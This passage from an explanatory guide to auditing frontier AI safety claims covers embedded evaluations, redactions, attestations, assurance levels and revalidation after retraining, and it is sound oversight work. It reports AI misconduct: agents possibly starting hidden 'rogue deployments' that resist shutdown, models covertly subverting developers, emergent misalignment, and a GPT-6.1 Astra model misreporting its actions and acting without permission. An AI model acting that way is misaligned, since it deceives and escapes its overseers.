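Outside researchers examined part of OpenAI's monitoring before most of these repairs. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, each sent one researcher to pilot an embedded evaluation, in which assessors work on a developer's premises. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried on 22 October.

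OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Ten weeks after the review ended, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, so these items have the status "reported done".

Nothing suggests that OpenAI's statement is untrue, but patches sometimes fail, or fix one version of a problem and leave a similar one open. The people who found a weakness are usually the best placed to check the repair, because they know how to reproduce it and can try variations. Checking should also take them much less time than finding it did. In this case, however, they worked with an escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, so they can't verify the repair unless OpenAI invites them back.

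OpenAI's statement covers vulnerabilities "affecting its production safeguards", which leaves open whether there were others. The answer is presumably in the 61-page internal report that OpenAI received, but the public got only a broad summary. Publishing just three counts would help the public without helping attackers: how many weaknesses the reviewers recorded, how many OpenAI says it has repaired, and how many of those repairs someone else has checked.

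The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. A successful retest of each patch would show that the known weaknesses were gone, but the new parts of the system would need their own assessment.

METR and Apollo Research may be able to verify several rows of the table under the November agreements. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that worked covertly against its developers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the agreements fall short of the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. For example, OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo can speak to,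 and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.

Verification is still possible despite these limits. If OpenAI gives METR the current monitoring system and lets it test the old weaknesses again, METR can verify those repairs without interviewing anyone. But to verify a commitment such as monitoring *all* tool-using training, the assessor has to pick some training runs at random and check whether the monitors were on. If OpenAI picks the runs, the assessor can verify only that those runs were monitored.

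### How items close without a repair

The simplest way to avoid a repair is to keep moving the date. Each postponement may have a good reason, so no single one looks like a refusal. In the invented case, Brandt had a good reason for his first delay, because the fraud specialist really did start late. If the tracker held only the current date, he would look punctual however often he moved it. Listing the original date beside it, as in the federal plans, makes the delay visible. After a third postponement for the same reason, the auditor should ask whether the work has begun. If a commitment has no date, as with OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework, the auditor can't show that it is late.

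When an auditor closes an item on the developer's word, the tracker shows it going straight from "reported done" to "closed", often on the same day, with no verifier listed or with the item's owner listed as the verifier. This isn't always dishonest. An auditor with 80 open items and a week left may decide to trust the developer on the easy ones. The auditor can do that openly by leaving those items at "reported done" and saying so in the report, as METR and Redwood did.

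Merging is harder to spot. Suppose the invented developer proposes replacing all three gaps with one item, "improve safeguard testing", because they concern the same safeguard. It then runs 1,693 attempts in plain English, passes, and closes the item. That would resolve gap A, but gaps B and C would disappear from the tracker without anyone having decided that they were resolved. A count catches this, because the number of items raised should equal the number still open plus the number closed. If the auditor raised three and the tracker now holds one, two are missing. There can be good reasons to handle items together, such as a shared cause, but each should keep its number and its own completion test.

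Paper repairs, which change only documents, are the most difficult, partly because they are sometimes the right ones. When a derivation is missing, writing it down may be all that the criterion requires. Narrowing the claim to 2.1% also leaves the safeguard unchanged, but it can change what people do. A bank that accepted the model because of the 1 in 100 figure might now add its own checks.

The auditor can ask whether the repair changed the system or a decision someone makes about it. An item in the tracker is suspicious if its evidence column lists only documents and the product, users and release decision are the same before and after the repair. Ishida's memo on item C could be such a case. If she had signed a page stating that 1% "reflects industry practice", the file would no longer be empty, but she would not have estimated how many frauds that allows. The completion test prevents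 this by naming the figures the memo must contain, but it can't make her think about them. The auditor might learn more by asking her how many successful frauds per month would have led her to refuse.

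## Evidence the auditor cannot see or cannot publish

Much of the evidence behind a safety claim is secret. A developer may refuse to show it to the auditor, or may show it but forbid the auditor to publish it. In the invented safeguard test, an auditor who can't see the 50 requests can't tell whether they resemble real fraud. An auditor who reads them under a confidentiality agreement can tell, but a bank that wants to use the model has to take the auditor's word for it.

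An auditor who is refused access to evidence must limit the conclusion to what the remaining evidence supports. If the auditor has seen the evidence but can't publish it, the conclusion can be as strong as the evidence allows, but readers can't check it. Giving the auditor more access doesn't help them. They need a second person who has seen the evidence, or good reason to think that the auditor is competent and has nothing to gain from a favorable verdict.

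Developers often show auditors only part of the evidence, and who selects that part can determine whether the auditor finds a problem. Suppose the invented developer has 200 records of suspected fraud since the release. Ten of them describe requests that got past the safeguard, and the auditor may read 30. If the auditor draws the 30 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten is about 81%. If the developer picks them, it can leave out all ten, and the auditor will see 30 clean records, just as at a developer with nothing to hide.

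### Good reasons for secrecy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, internal tools and detailed security documents among a developer's sensitive assets. A competitor could copy some of these, and an attacker could use others. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see certain material. An auditor who works for several AI companies might also carry one company's secrets to another.

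Some evidence is dangerous to reveal, such as the correct answers to a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Those answers may be worth hiding from everyone. Secrecy can also protect the audit, because a developer that sees an auditor's private test could train its model to pass it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view or train on an auditor's test material without consent.

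Most of these are stronger reasons not to publish a document than to refuse an auditor, who can sign a confidentiality agreement and read it on the developer's own device. Companies accept similar arrangements before a merger, when a "clean team" from one side reads the other side's confidential papers and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditor who is refused should ask why a supervised reading wouldn't be enough. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which could justify withholding a working weapon recipe, but hardly a memo on why 50 attempts were enough.

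Security reasons for withholding evidence can expire. Describing a flaw in a monitoring system is dangerous until the developer repairs it, and much less dangerous afterwards. When a developer withholds something for security, the auditor can ask it to set a date for reviewing the decision.

### Two versions of one document

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must keep its final records open to the public unless it finds a compelling reason to withhold them. In deciding, it must weigh the interests of whoever wants secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. LegalFix's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* reproduces the rule.

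A company that wants the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to protect a trade secret submits an affidavit, a sworn statement that the rule covers the information, and NRC staff review it. According to NRC slides, the affidavit details what the agency should withhold and what harm its release would cause. A related rule for environmental reviews, in CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information*, also provides for a non-proprietary summary of the general content. In practice, reactor suppliers usually file two versions of a technical report, a full one for NRC staff and a public one with the proprietary passages blanked out.

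The company has to justify secrecy to the regulator, which reads the full text before deciding. In frontier AI, by contrast, the developer usually decides what to redact, and an outside reviewer can at most comment on the decision afterwards.

The invented developer could also produce two versions, without waiting for a regulator. The full version would contain all 50 requests. The public version might state that 30 were for phishing messages, 15 for forged invoices and 5 for fake bank websites, and that all 50 were in English. A fraud investigator could then see that nobody had tested requests in other languages or requests for telephone scripts. The public version would expose much of gap B without helping a fraudster.

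### Four tests of a redaction

When a developer blacks out passages in a document that METR has read in full, METR applies four tests:

- Scope: what kind of information is missing, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons that the developer gives in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
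- Materiality: whether any hidden passage is material to METR's substantive disagreements with the document.

Anthropic made five redactions in its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

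Materiality matters most for the conclusion. Even if Anthropic had an excellent reason to hide a passage, readers could not check an argument that depended on it. METR's version of the test is a little narrow because it covers only disagreements, and a hidden passage that persuaded METR to agree would matter just as much to a reader. METR partly addresses this by stating that the redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions and by marking the places where it had some.

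The tests also covered only the five passages. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published its answers to the reviewers' questions, though those answers changed several of METR's opinions. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models. METR objected that Anthropic needed to look further into why. Anthropic then privately gave METR some information about the cause, and METR dropped the objection. The public knows the information satisfied METR, but not what it was.

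Anthropic saw METR's own review before publication. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and disclosed the rewording. An auditor can apply the same four tests to changes like this in the audit report.

### Formal attestation

An attestation is a formal statement by the company that something is true. It lets an auditor report a fact without publishing the evidence for it, and makes the company answerable if the statement is false. An employee's remark in an interview doesn't commit the company in that way.

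Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a fair reason for such a rule, since an employee may be wrong or may be guessing about another team's work, and the company should have a chance to correct the mistake before publication. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo needs the logs, and OpenAI controls access to those too. The rule therefore works best when the auditor can get the records for anything an employee is likely to mention.

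An attestation adds no evidence. The auditor should write "the developer has attested that the monitor was on", and reserve "the monitor was on" for cases where someone independent has checked. Auditors can also give attestations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish a summary of its audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This is an easy way to stop the company from quoting only the favorable sentences.

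### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after seeing very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal information, statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
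| AAL-2, moderate | Months; safety cases, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; every model and record, and all relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

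At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, but still assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

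The levels mostly describe what the auditor could see. An AAL-3 audit might produce a one-page public summary. Readers would know that the auditor had seen nearly everything, but they couldn't follow the reasoning. An audit report should therefore state separately how much the auditor saw and how much of that the public can read.

The strength of an audit depends on who selects the evidence as well as how much the auditor can see. If the developer chooses the sample at AAL-2, the assumption that the sample is representative is very hard to defend, and the audit drops back towards AAL-1 on that point. A single level for the whole audit can hide this, so it makes sense to give one for each major claim.

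### How much a refusal proves

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but under that standard missing evidence leads only to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer.

How much an auditor can infer from a refusal to share a document depends on how often developers refuse when the document is harmless. Suppose that, before the auditor asks for a memo, there is a 20% chance that it would undermine the claim. Suppose also that developers refuse to show damaging memos 90% of the time and harmless ones 30% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance that the memo is damaging to about 43%. If developers refuse to show harmless memos 80% of the time, because their lawyers routinely refuse such requests, the chance rises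 only to about 22%.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers. A more defensible rule is to give the developer no credit for evidence it withholds. The auditor writes the conclusion as if the memo did not exist, and records the refusal and the reason given. If the developer also turned down a supervised reading, the auditor should record that too, since a developer with a harmless memo would have less reason to refuse one.

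### Four companies and a silent exit

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which unpublished facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report.

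METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mainly examines whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and they received a draft only as a courtesy a week before the planned date. This was a real improvement on the general veto that Anthropic held over METR's reviews earlier in 2026. The companies had other forms of control, which METR discloses:

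- A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its unpublished information.
- A company could redact or anonymise any unpublished information about itself. METR noted this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR pushed back on redactions only above a relatively high bar, because it depends on good relations with the companies.
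- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The silent exit is the most serious of these because it affects which companies appear at all. A fifth company might have started, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing. Even if no company left, each knew it could, which gave METR a reason to be careful. Announcing the participants at the start would solve this, but some might then have declined to take part. METR could also publish how many companies started, without naming them.

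METR stands by its conclusions in light of all this and states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else that was important to them. This is a materiality test, and readers have to trust METR to have applied it well. METR admits that the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, which made its argument look weaker than it was. Deletions that hid evidence against those claims would be more worrying, and METR's statement rules out only important deletions of this kind.

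### The terms of embedded assessment

The terms of an embedded assessment must cover far more than one document. The table compares OpenAI's four November 2026 agreements with METR's industry report and with Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in September.

| Assessor | What it can see | What the company controls | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at four companies | Most capable internal models; unpublished information | Which unpublished facts appear; silent exit | A report that the companies could not veto |
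| Apollo, at OpenAI | Relevant code, training data and training runs, and checkpoints (saved versions of a model), for four months | Staff contacts; redactions; withholding on agreed grounds | Two reports, with methods and limits |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | The run selected; agreed access and resources | Reports to come |
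| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents, for six weeks | Which models, documents and researchers | Nothing about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Little public detail | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | "Access comparable to an employee's" | Many details still unsettled; Anthropic pays | Unsettled |

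Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. Six Apollo researchers will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

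UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to the claims it is assessing and to agreed models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The same rules apply when OpenAI asks Apollo to redact a report. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence is published with them. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

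Disclosing a redaction is better than hiding it. Suppose Apollo concludes that training did reward subversion, and OpenAI asks it to remove the training data that shows this from its report. Apollo can still state the conclusion and add that the main evidence is confidential. Readers would then know the conclusion and why they can't check it. But if OpenAI publicly disagreed, they would find it hard to tell who was right, because the evidence that could settle the dispute would be secret.

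### What the critics object to, and the replies

Critics most often complain that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised. He made that pledge after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators such access (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). thezvi points out that the November assessors have short engagements and no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

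Chat messages matter when a derivation is missing because the earliest dated reason for a number may be a single line in one of them. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though checking this was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. These agreements would give an auditor little help in tracing an unsupported claim unless the assessors were already studying it.

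Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. "Why are we having these conversations at all?" he asked his colleagues. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. They may have a grievance, but they know the company's records better than most critics do. The dismissals could make current staff more cautious when answering assessors' questions, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds.

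OpenAI replies that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems. According to ITPro, the company expects this access to help them find failures it had not anticipated, and describes the agreements as a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model. Examining those decisions would be close to asking for a derivation. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step, but says a truly independent assessment needs access equal to an employee's, including to records the developer would rather hide.

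Although OpenAI chooses Apollo's contacts, Apollo can suggest names, which helps if it already knows whom to ask for. The promise not to withhold unfavourable information is valuable but hard to enforce, because the auditor cannot tell whether a refusal is meant to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation of disputes over access, and arbitration over redactions. A mediator who could read the withheld document would make the promise much easier to check.

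Even full access is of limited use without time. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. An auditor in this position has formally had access to evidence that nobody has properly read, and should list it separately from the evidence that a person examined. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, as the magazine discloses.)

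Anthropic's stated terms offer wider access, but the company chose an evaluator with closer commercial ties. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators who watch models in training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, its programming agent, is also at Accenture.

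On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they asked that evaluators not be owned or governed by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business, but nothing suggests that its pay depends on its findings.

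Anthropic answers that the work is urgent and that nobody has yet set up a better way to fund it. In the long term, it wants pooled or government funding. It plans to name more evaluators, and was in talks with METR about METR taking part at its own expense. Accenture will also evaluate other AI companies. These replies are reasonable, but a date for the change in funding would strengthen them.

Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have also questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Because Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, thezvi thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

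These ties do the most damage when the evidence is secret, because readers then have only the auditor's judgement to rely on. When an auditor publishes its tests and data, readers can check the reasoning themselves, and it matters much less who paid for the audit. The less an auditor can publish, the more independent it needs to be, and a developer that insists on heavy redaction has an additional reason to accept an auditor with no stake in the result.

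### Wording a conclusion that rests on hidden evidence

An auditor who has relied on secret evidence, or gone without it, should tell the reader:

1. what the auditor asked for, what the developer provided, and who chose it;
2. the developer's reason for secrecy, and whether the auditor accepts it;
3. who else has seen the evidence;
4. what the auditor would have concluded from the public evidence alone.

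The last item is the most useful because it shows how much of the conclusion readers are taking on trust. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research contained a similar statement. These statements belong next to the conclusion they limit, because readers can easily miss them in an appendix.

The following examples all concern the invented safeguard, under different assumptions about what the developer allowed. If the developer refused to show the 50 requests, the auditor could write:

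> We asked for the 50 test requests. The developer declined because it believes they would help people defeat the safeguard. It also declined to let us read them on its premises. We do not know whether the requests resemble real fraud, so we give the test no weight on this point. The claim remains unsupported, though the refusal does not show that it is false.

If the auditor read the requests but can't print them:

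> We read all 50 requests on the developer's premises. They omit several common methods of fraud, so the result does not support a claim about real misuse. We agree that publishing the requests would help fraudsters. Readers cannot check our judgement from this report, but the regulator holds the full list. We would have reached no conclusion about how realistic the requests are if we had seen only the public evidence.

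If the auditor has only the developer's formal statement that the safeguard was always on:

> The developer has attested in writing that the safeguard ran without interruption in March, but we have not seen the logs. If this statement is wrong, our conclusion about the number of successful requests in March would not hold.

The hardest case is an interview that the auditor may not report. Silence would mislead readers, and a heavy hint would break the agreement. Under terms like Apollo's, the auditor could write:

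> Any conclusion we reached about March would depend on whether the safeguard ran without interruption, which we could not establish from the records available to us. We asked the developer to attest to information from an employee about this, and it declined. We therefore reach no conclusion about how many harmful requests succeeded in March, and this report does not confirm that the safeguard was on.

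## Keeping an audit valid when the model is retrained

Suppose the regulator has closed every item on the invented safeguard, and the developer then retrains its model. All the evidence in the file concerns the old version, so someone has to decide how much of it applies to the new one.

Older industries face this question too, but they can usually limit how much they recheck. When a nuclear plant replaces a pump, engineers know which systems the pump serves. They redo the calculations for those systems and leave the rest, because a new pump doesn't weaken a pipe support in another building. According to Lee and colleagues, the safety justification for a conventional system is largely settled after validation, until the next design change or certification cycle.

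Training can change behaviours it wasn't meant to change, because it can adjust billions of a model's weights at once and each weight may contribute to many unrelated behaviours. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. An engineer who repeated only the coding tests would have missed this.

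A newer version can also be worse than the one it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and more inclined to proceed with a task without asking permission. OpenAI found this by testing the new model rather than relying on the old model's results, which would have looked reassuring.

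Many retrainings probably leave most behaviour roughly unchanged, but nobody can tell from a description of the training which behaviours stayed the same. The auditor therefore needs to state why each piece of evidence still applies to the retrained model.

### A procedure for each new checkpoint

1. Tie every claim to one checkpoint and one configuration.
2. List the conditions that would void the claim, before anyone plans the next change.
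3. After a change, sort the evidence into reusable, reusable with a check, and void.
4. Reopen every item that relied on void evidence, and any item whose check fails.

A hash identifies a checkpoint. It is a short code computed from the model's file, and in practice it changes if even one weight changes. A product name is not enough, because a developer can change the model behind the name.

The configuration is everything else that affects the result, including the model's standing instructions, its tools, the filters around it and the people who can use it. It should also include the stage of development. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring while it trains a model, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. Evidence that a sandbox holds is therefore central to a claim about training, but is of little use for a claim about the same checkpoint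 on a customer's computer.

Lee and colleagues point out that a business building on someone else's model can't freeze the configuration it tested, because the supplier may update the model without notice. A bank that relies on the invented safeguard would need a contract requiring the developer to announce each new checkpoint before switching to it.

The conditions that void a claim should be observable events. For the invented safeguard, they might be any change to the model's weights, a new filter setting, a new tool, access for a new group of customers, or the online publication of a method that defeats the safeguard. The last can happen even if the developer changes nothing. "A material change in capability" is too vague unless the developer adds a measurement or names the person who decides whether one has occurred.

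The invented file is now larger than it was. The developer has repaired the safeguard, which consists of a filter that reads each request and the model's own refusals. Lars Brandt's team has drawn up a list of real fraud methods, and Ruth Okafor's team has run 299 fresh attempts based on it, none successful. The filter stopped 280 of them, and the model refused the other 19. After the retraining, the auditor sorts the evidence like this:

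| Evidence (invented case) | What it depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist that asks for the reason behind the number of attempts | The company's procedure | Reusable |
| List of fraud methods | What fraudsters want from the model | Reusable with a check: can the new model do anything new that would interest them? |
| 280 requests stopped by the filter | The filter and its settings | Reusable with a check: are both identical? |
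| 19 requests refused by the model | The model's weights | Void |
| Mei Ishida's memo accepting the 1% limit | Expected attempts and harm per success | Reusable with a check: would a success now do more harm? |

Item A reopens because part of its test is void. Items B and C stay closed if their checks pass. But both checks would fail if the new model could hold a convincing telephone conversation, because fraudsters would ask for something the list omits and each success might cost a victim more. Retraining can make a limit unacceptable even when the success rate doesn't change.

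A fault found in one checkpoint can also affect others. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its training process to make every downstream use of a misaligned model easy to identify, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. An auditor needs a record of these uses to know which other audit files to reopen.

### How much are 299 old attempts worth?

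An auditor who doesn't know which part of the safeguard stopped each request has to weight the old test as a whole. The developer needs 299 failed attempts to support its limit of 1 in 100. If each old attempt counts as a fraction w of a new one, the developer needs 299 × (1 − w) new failed attempts. That is none if the old results count in full, 150 if they count for half, and 299 if they count for nothing.

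The weight affects how easily a bad safeguard can pass. Suppose retraining has raised the true success rate to 1%, which makes the published claim barely false, or to 2%.

| Weight of the old results (invented case) | New attempts | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Nine-tenths | 30 | 74% | 55% |
| Half | 150 | 22% | 5% |
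| Zero | 299 | 5% | 0.2% |

Only giving zero weight to test results from before the retraining keeps the chance of wrongly passing at 5% without assuming anything about what retraining does. If those results keep full weight, the developer could retrain every month for years and never test the safeguard again.

A developer who chooses half weight without a reason has recreated gap A, even if that weight sounds prudent, because the file now lacks a reason for one-half just as it used to lack one for 50 attempts. The choice is also easy to abuse, because someone who can run only 30 attempts can work backwards to a weight of nine-tenths.

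A record of earlier retrainings could supply part of a derivation. Suppose the developer tested the safeguard thoroughly before and after each of the model's last ten retrainings and never found that it had got worse. By the same method that gives 5.8% for 50 attempts, ten clean retrainings are still compatible with a chance of up to 26% that the next one weakens the safeguard. The earlier retrainings also have to resemble the next one, so the record would be weak evidence about a new training method.

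When the developer knows what stopped each request, it is better to avoid a single weight. If the filter reads only the request, always gives the same answer to the same text, and hasn't changed, it will stop the same 280 requests again. Okafor then has to rerun only the 19 that reached the model. If the new model refuses all 19, she has 299 results that apply to the new system, and she can explain why each one does.

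Okafor can't use this shortcut if the developer used the 299 requests in training, because the model may have learned to refuse those in particular. In that case, Okafor has to start again with fresh requests. Attacks spread over a conversation also need new attempts, because a fraudster's next message depends on the model's last reply.

### Who decides that evidence carries over?

The FDA can authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the protocol for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

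The main advantage is that the FDA approves the test before anyone knows the result. The hypothetical developer could agree with its regulator to retrain monthly on new customer conversations, provided that it keeps the same filter, the new model passes a specified test, and it restores the old checkpoint after a failure. This would prevent anyone from choosing a weight of nine-tenths because time was short.

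But such plans suit products with a narrow purpose. If software looks for tumours in scans, the manufacturer can compare the software's output with the correct diagnosis. A general model has no complete list of outputs, so a plan could cover the fraud safeguard much more easily than a claim that the whole model poses little risk.

A dynamic safety case is a safety argument that is updated as the system changes. Lee and colleagues propose linking its claims to live measurements, so that each round of design or testing updates the case. Separate software would check the case for completeness and consistency, and a registry would keep the approved versions. An auditor could then see which claims depend on a measurement that has just changed, without spending days tracing them by hand.

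Automatic updating can also hide a warrant that no longer holds. Suppose the invented developer reruns the same 299 requests every night, and the safety case always shows zero successes. If some of those requests have leaked into the training data, the reason for trusting the figure is gone, even though the figure is up to date. A person still has to reread the warrants periodically, on dates the developer sets.

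The EU's Code of Practice makes the developer responsible for noticing when its Model Report is out of date. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), describes how the company applies this rule. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI will update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples of what could undermine that basis include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses, and serious incidents.

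OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A planned release is a weaker reason to skip an update than it seems, because plans change. A developer that had skipped an update because GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October would have been left with the old report when the release fell through.

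Under the Code, a developer can rely on an earlier model's assessment if the newer model is "similarly safe or safer". Roughly, this means the newer model raises no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and has no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. This is a reasonable derivation for claims about capability, but it works less well for safeguards. Retraining could weaken the invented model's refusals without raising any benchmark score, and nobody would know until they tested for it.

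### OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026

OpenAI addressed changes during training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. News reports presented the safety case as a requirement, but an auditor could not report a breach only because the documentation fell short of a safety case.

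*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the review that follows. Another member of the team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all related runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. Auditors should get enough access to verify the argument. thezvi's list of the guidelines' headings is consistent with this account and includes dissents, senior approvals and pausing.

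The dissent is the most useful part for an auditor because it is a dated record of the doubts people had before the decision, and the response shows how the team dealt with them. The dissent will be weaker if its author reports to the person who wants the run to continue. The vetoes have a similar limitation because everyone named is a senior manager at one company. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff.

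A plan to pause also needs a way to stop the work. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI introduced a central system in November that gives each research task an identifier and can halt it within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If the control system fails, it blocks all requests until service returns. Even with this system, somebody still has to notice that the justification no longer applies. An auditor could pick some task identifiers at random and check whether each approval names the checkpoint now running.

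The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and exclude internal and external deployment. OpenAI's November account partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. Even with both requirements, OpenAI still needs to justify relying on old evidence. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. That was sensible, but the company needs a reason to believe that good behaviour in a small run predicts good behaviour in a much larger one.

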